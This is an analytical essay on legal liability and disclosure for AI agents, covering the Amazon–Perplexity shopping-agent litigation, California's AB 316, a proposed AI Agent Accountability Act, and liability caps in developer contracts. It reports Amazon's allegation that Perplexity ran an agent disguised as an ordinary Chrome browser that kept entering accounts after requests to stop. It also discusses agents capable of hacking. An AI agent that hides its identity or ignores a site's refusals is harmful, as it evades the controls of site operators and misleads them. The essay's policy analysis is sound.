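Amazon accuses Perplexity of covertly entering private customer accounts, creating security risks and ignoring repeated requests to stop. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports Amazon's claim that the companies agreed in 2024 to pause shopping by AI agents, and that Perplexity later resumed it with an agent disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity replies that people should be free to choose which AI shops for them. NDTV's *Amazon Loses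 US Court Ban On Perplexity's AI Shopping Tools* reports its argument that Amazon wants to block agents because they don't look at Amazon's advertisements.

In March 2026 a federal judge temporarily barred Perplexity's agent from Amazon, finding strong evidence that Perplexity had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed that order on 4 August. It reasoned that the shoppers who directed the agent, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) quotes the judges' concern that a ban "would impair consumer choice". MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that on 10 September the court left its decision in place.

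In Amazon's lawsuit over Perplexity's AI shopping agent, the court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win under computer-access laws and should not have a temporary ban. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, goes too far in concluding that websites now face agent traffic "no statute lets them bar". The lawsuit continues, and different facts could change the result, for instance if an agent acted without a user's direction.

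The ruling still weakens the incentive to identify an agent, because Amazon has so far failed to get a court to stop one that it says was disguised. It also shows that legal responsibility and technical attribution can differ. The shopper may legally be the one who entered the site, even though her visit and the agent's may look the same in Amazon's log. If they do, and the agent orders the wrong item, Amazon can identify her account but can't tell whether she or the agent clicked "buy".

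Senator Mark Warner has proposed a federal registry of trusted agents, which could help websites recognise them. CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* reports that he also wants agents to act as fiduciaries, required to put their users' interests first. A registry would identify the product but not the person who instructed it.

### Liability for what an agent does

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from using the defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The refund retailer could not use this defence, but it could still argue that its conduct did not cause the loss, that nobody could have foreseen the error, or that another company shared the fault.

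Those remaining arguments make records more valuable. If the retailer can show that it limited refunds to $100 and that the developer's update removed the limit, it may shift part of the cost to the developer. Without records, its lawyers can only assert this. The developer has the same reason to record which version it supplied and what it told the retailer about the change.

A bill in Congress would go further for hacking. Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026, the day after the hearing. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that it would make both operators and developers criminally and civilly liable. It would work as follows, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*:

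- **Operators** would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage or loss by hacking.
- **Developers** would be liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to take reasonable safeguards.
- **The federal and state attorneys general** could sue to stop operators and developers from committing or attempting hacking offences.

The bill is still a proposal, and President Trump has repeatedly rejected further AI regulation. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* reports that Warner and two other Democrats have since introduced a separate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act.

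Hawley argues that liability would give companies "every incentive to keep their products safe". Liability would also affect what they record and what they publish, perhaps in different ways. A developer accused of failing to take reasonable safeguards would want complete logs, dated tests and proof of how fast it responded. But the same documents could show that it knew its agent could hack. A prosecutor could find this evidence especially easily in a published system card that describes hacking ability.

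The phrase "had reason to know" limits the benefit of ignorance, since a developer could not escape responsibility simply by refusing to test an obviously capable agent, but it does not make publication more attractive. Suppose good records cost the refund retailer $20,000 a year and reduce its expected losses in court by $100,000. Suppose also that publishing its 45-minute revocation time would bring in $30,000 of extra profit from customers who value openness but add $60,000 in expected claims, because lawyers could compare it with a rival's faster time. The retailer would then keep the records but not publish its revocation time.

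In Verrecchia's model, this works like a higher cost of disclosure. Product liability can also encourage disclosure, because manufacturers may be liable for failing to warn customers about a known danger. But a warning that "the agent may issue incorrect refunds" could satisfy a lawyer without telling customers how often this happens. A law requiring every company to publish the same statistic would reduce the disadvantage of publishing first, and it could also bar courts from treating publication itself as an admission of fault.

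### What contracts settle in private

Contracts could cover many deployers that the state laws leave out. A retailer can ask its supplier for logs, a limit on how long revocation takes, or compensation for mistakes, but it has little bargaining power if it accepts standard terms.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard business terms made customers responsible for activity under their accounts. Each company promised to defend customers against claims that its service infringed intellectual property, but this would not cover a wrong payment or a deleted database. Both capped most other liability at roughly what the customer had paid over the previous 12 months. Under such a cap, a retailer paying $2,000 a month could recover at most $24,000 from the developer, even if its AI agent had sent $300,000 to the wrong people.

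These caps weaken the kind of warranty Grossman had in mind. A warranty capped at a year's fees costs the developer little even if its agent is unreliable, so a customer can learn almost nothing from it about the agent's reliability. A reasonable argument for a cap is that the developer can't see which credentials a customer gives the agent and would otherwise be insuring the customer's choices.

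A large customer could negotiate better terms, such as requiring the supplier to keep logs for six months, hand them over within two days of a request, and confirm within five minutes that a revoked credential no longer works. The supplier would then have to measure its revocation time to know whether it was in breach. If it agreed to the five-minute limit and met it, that would be strong evidence that technical limits were not why it had previously failed to disclose its revocation time.

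The EU will make part of this compulsory. Article 25 of the AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the suppliers must provide. Without such an agreement, a developer may be unable to report what happened inside a supplier's service, because it depends on the supplier for that information. The Omnibus allows authorities to fine companies that breach this duty, which applies from the same postponed dates.

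Business contracts are usually confidential, however. The retailer might get an exact revocation time from its supplier, and even a refund if the supplier misses it. But a shopper whose card the agent charged by mistake is not a party to that contract, and neither company would have to tell her the revocation time.
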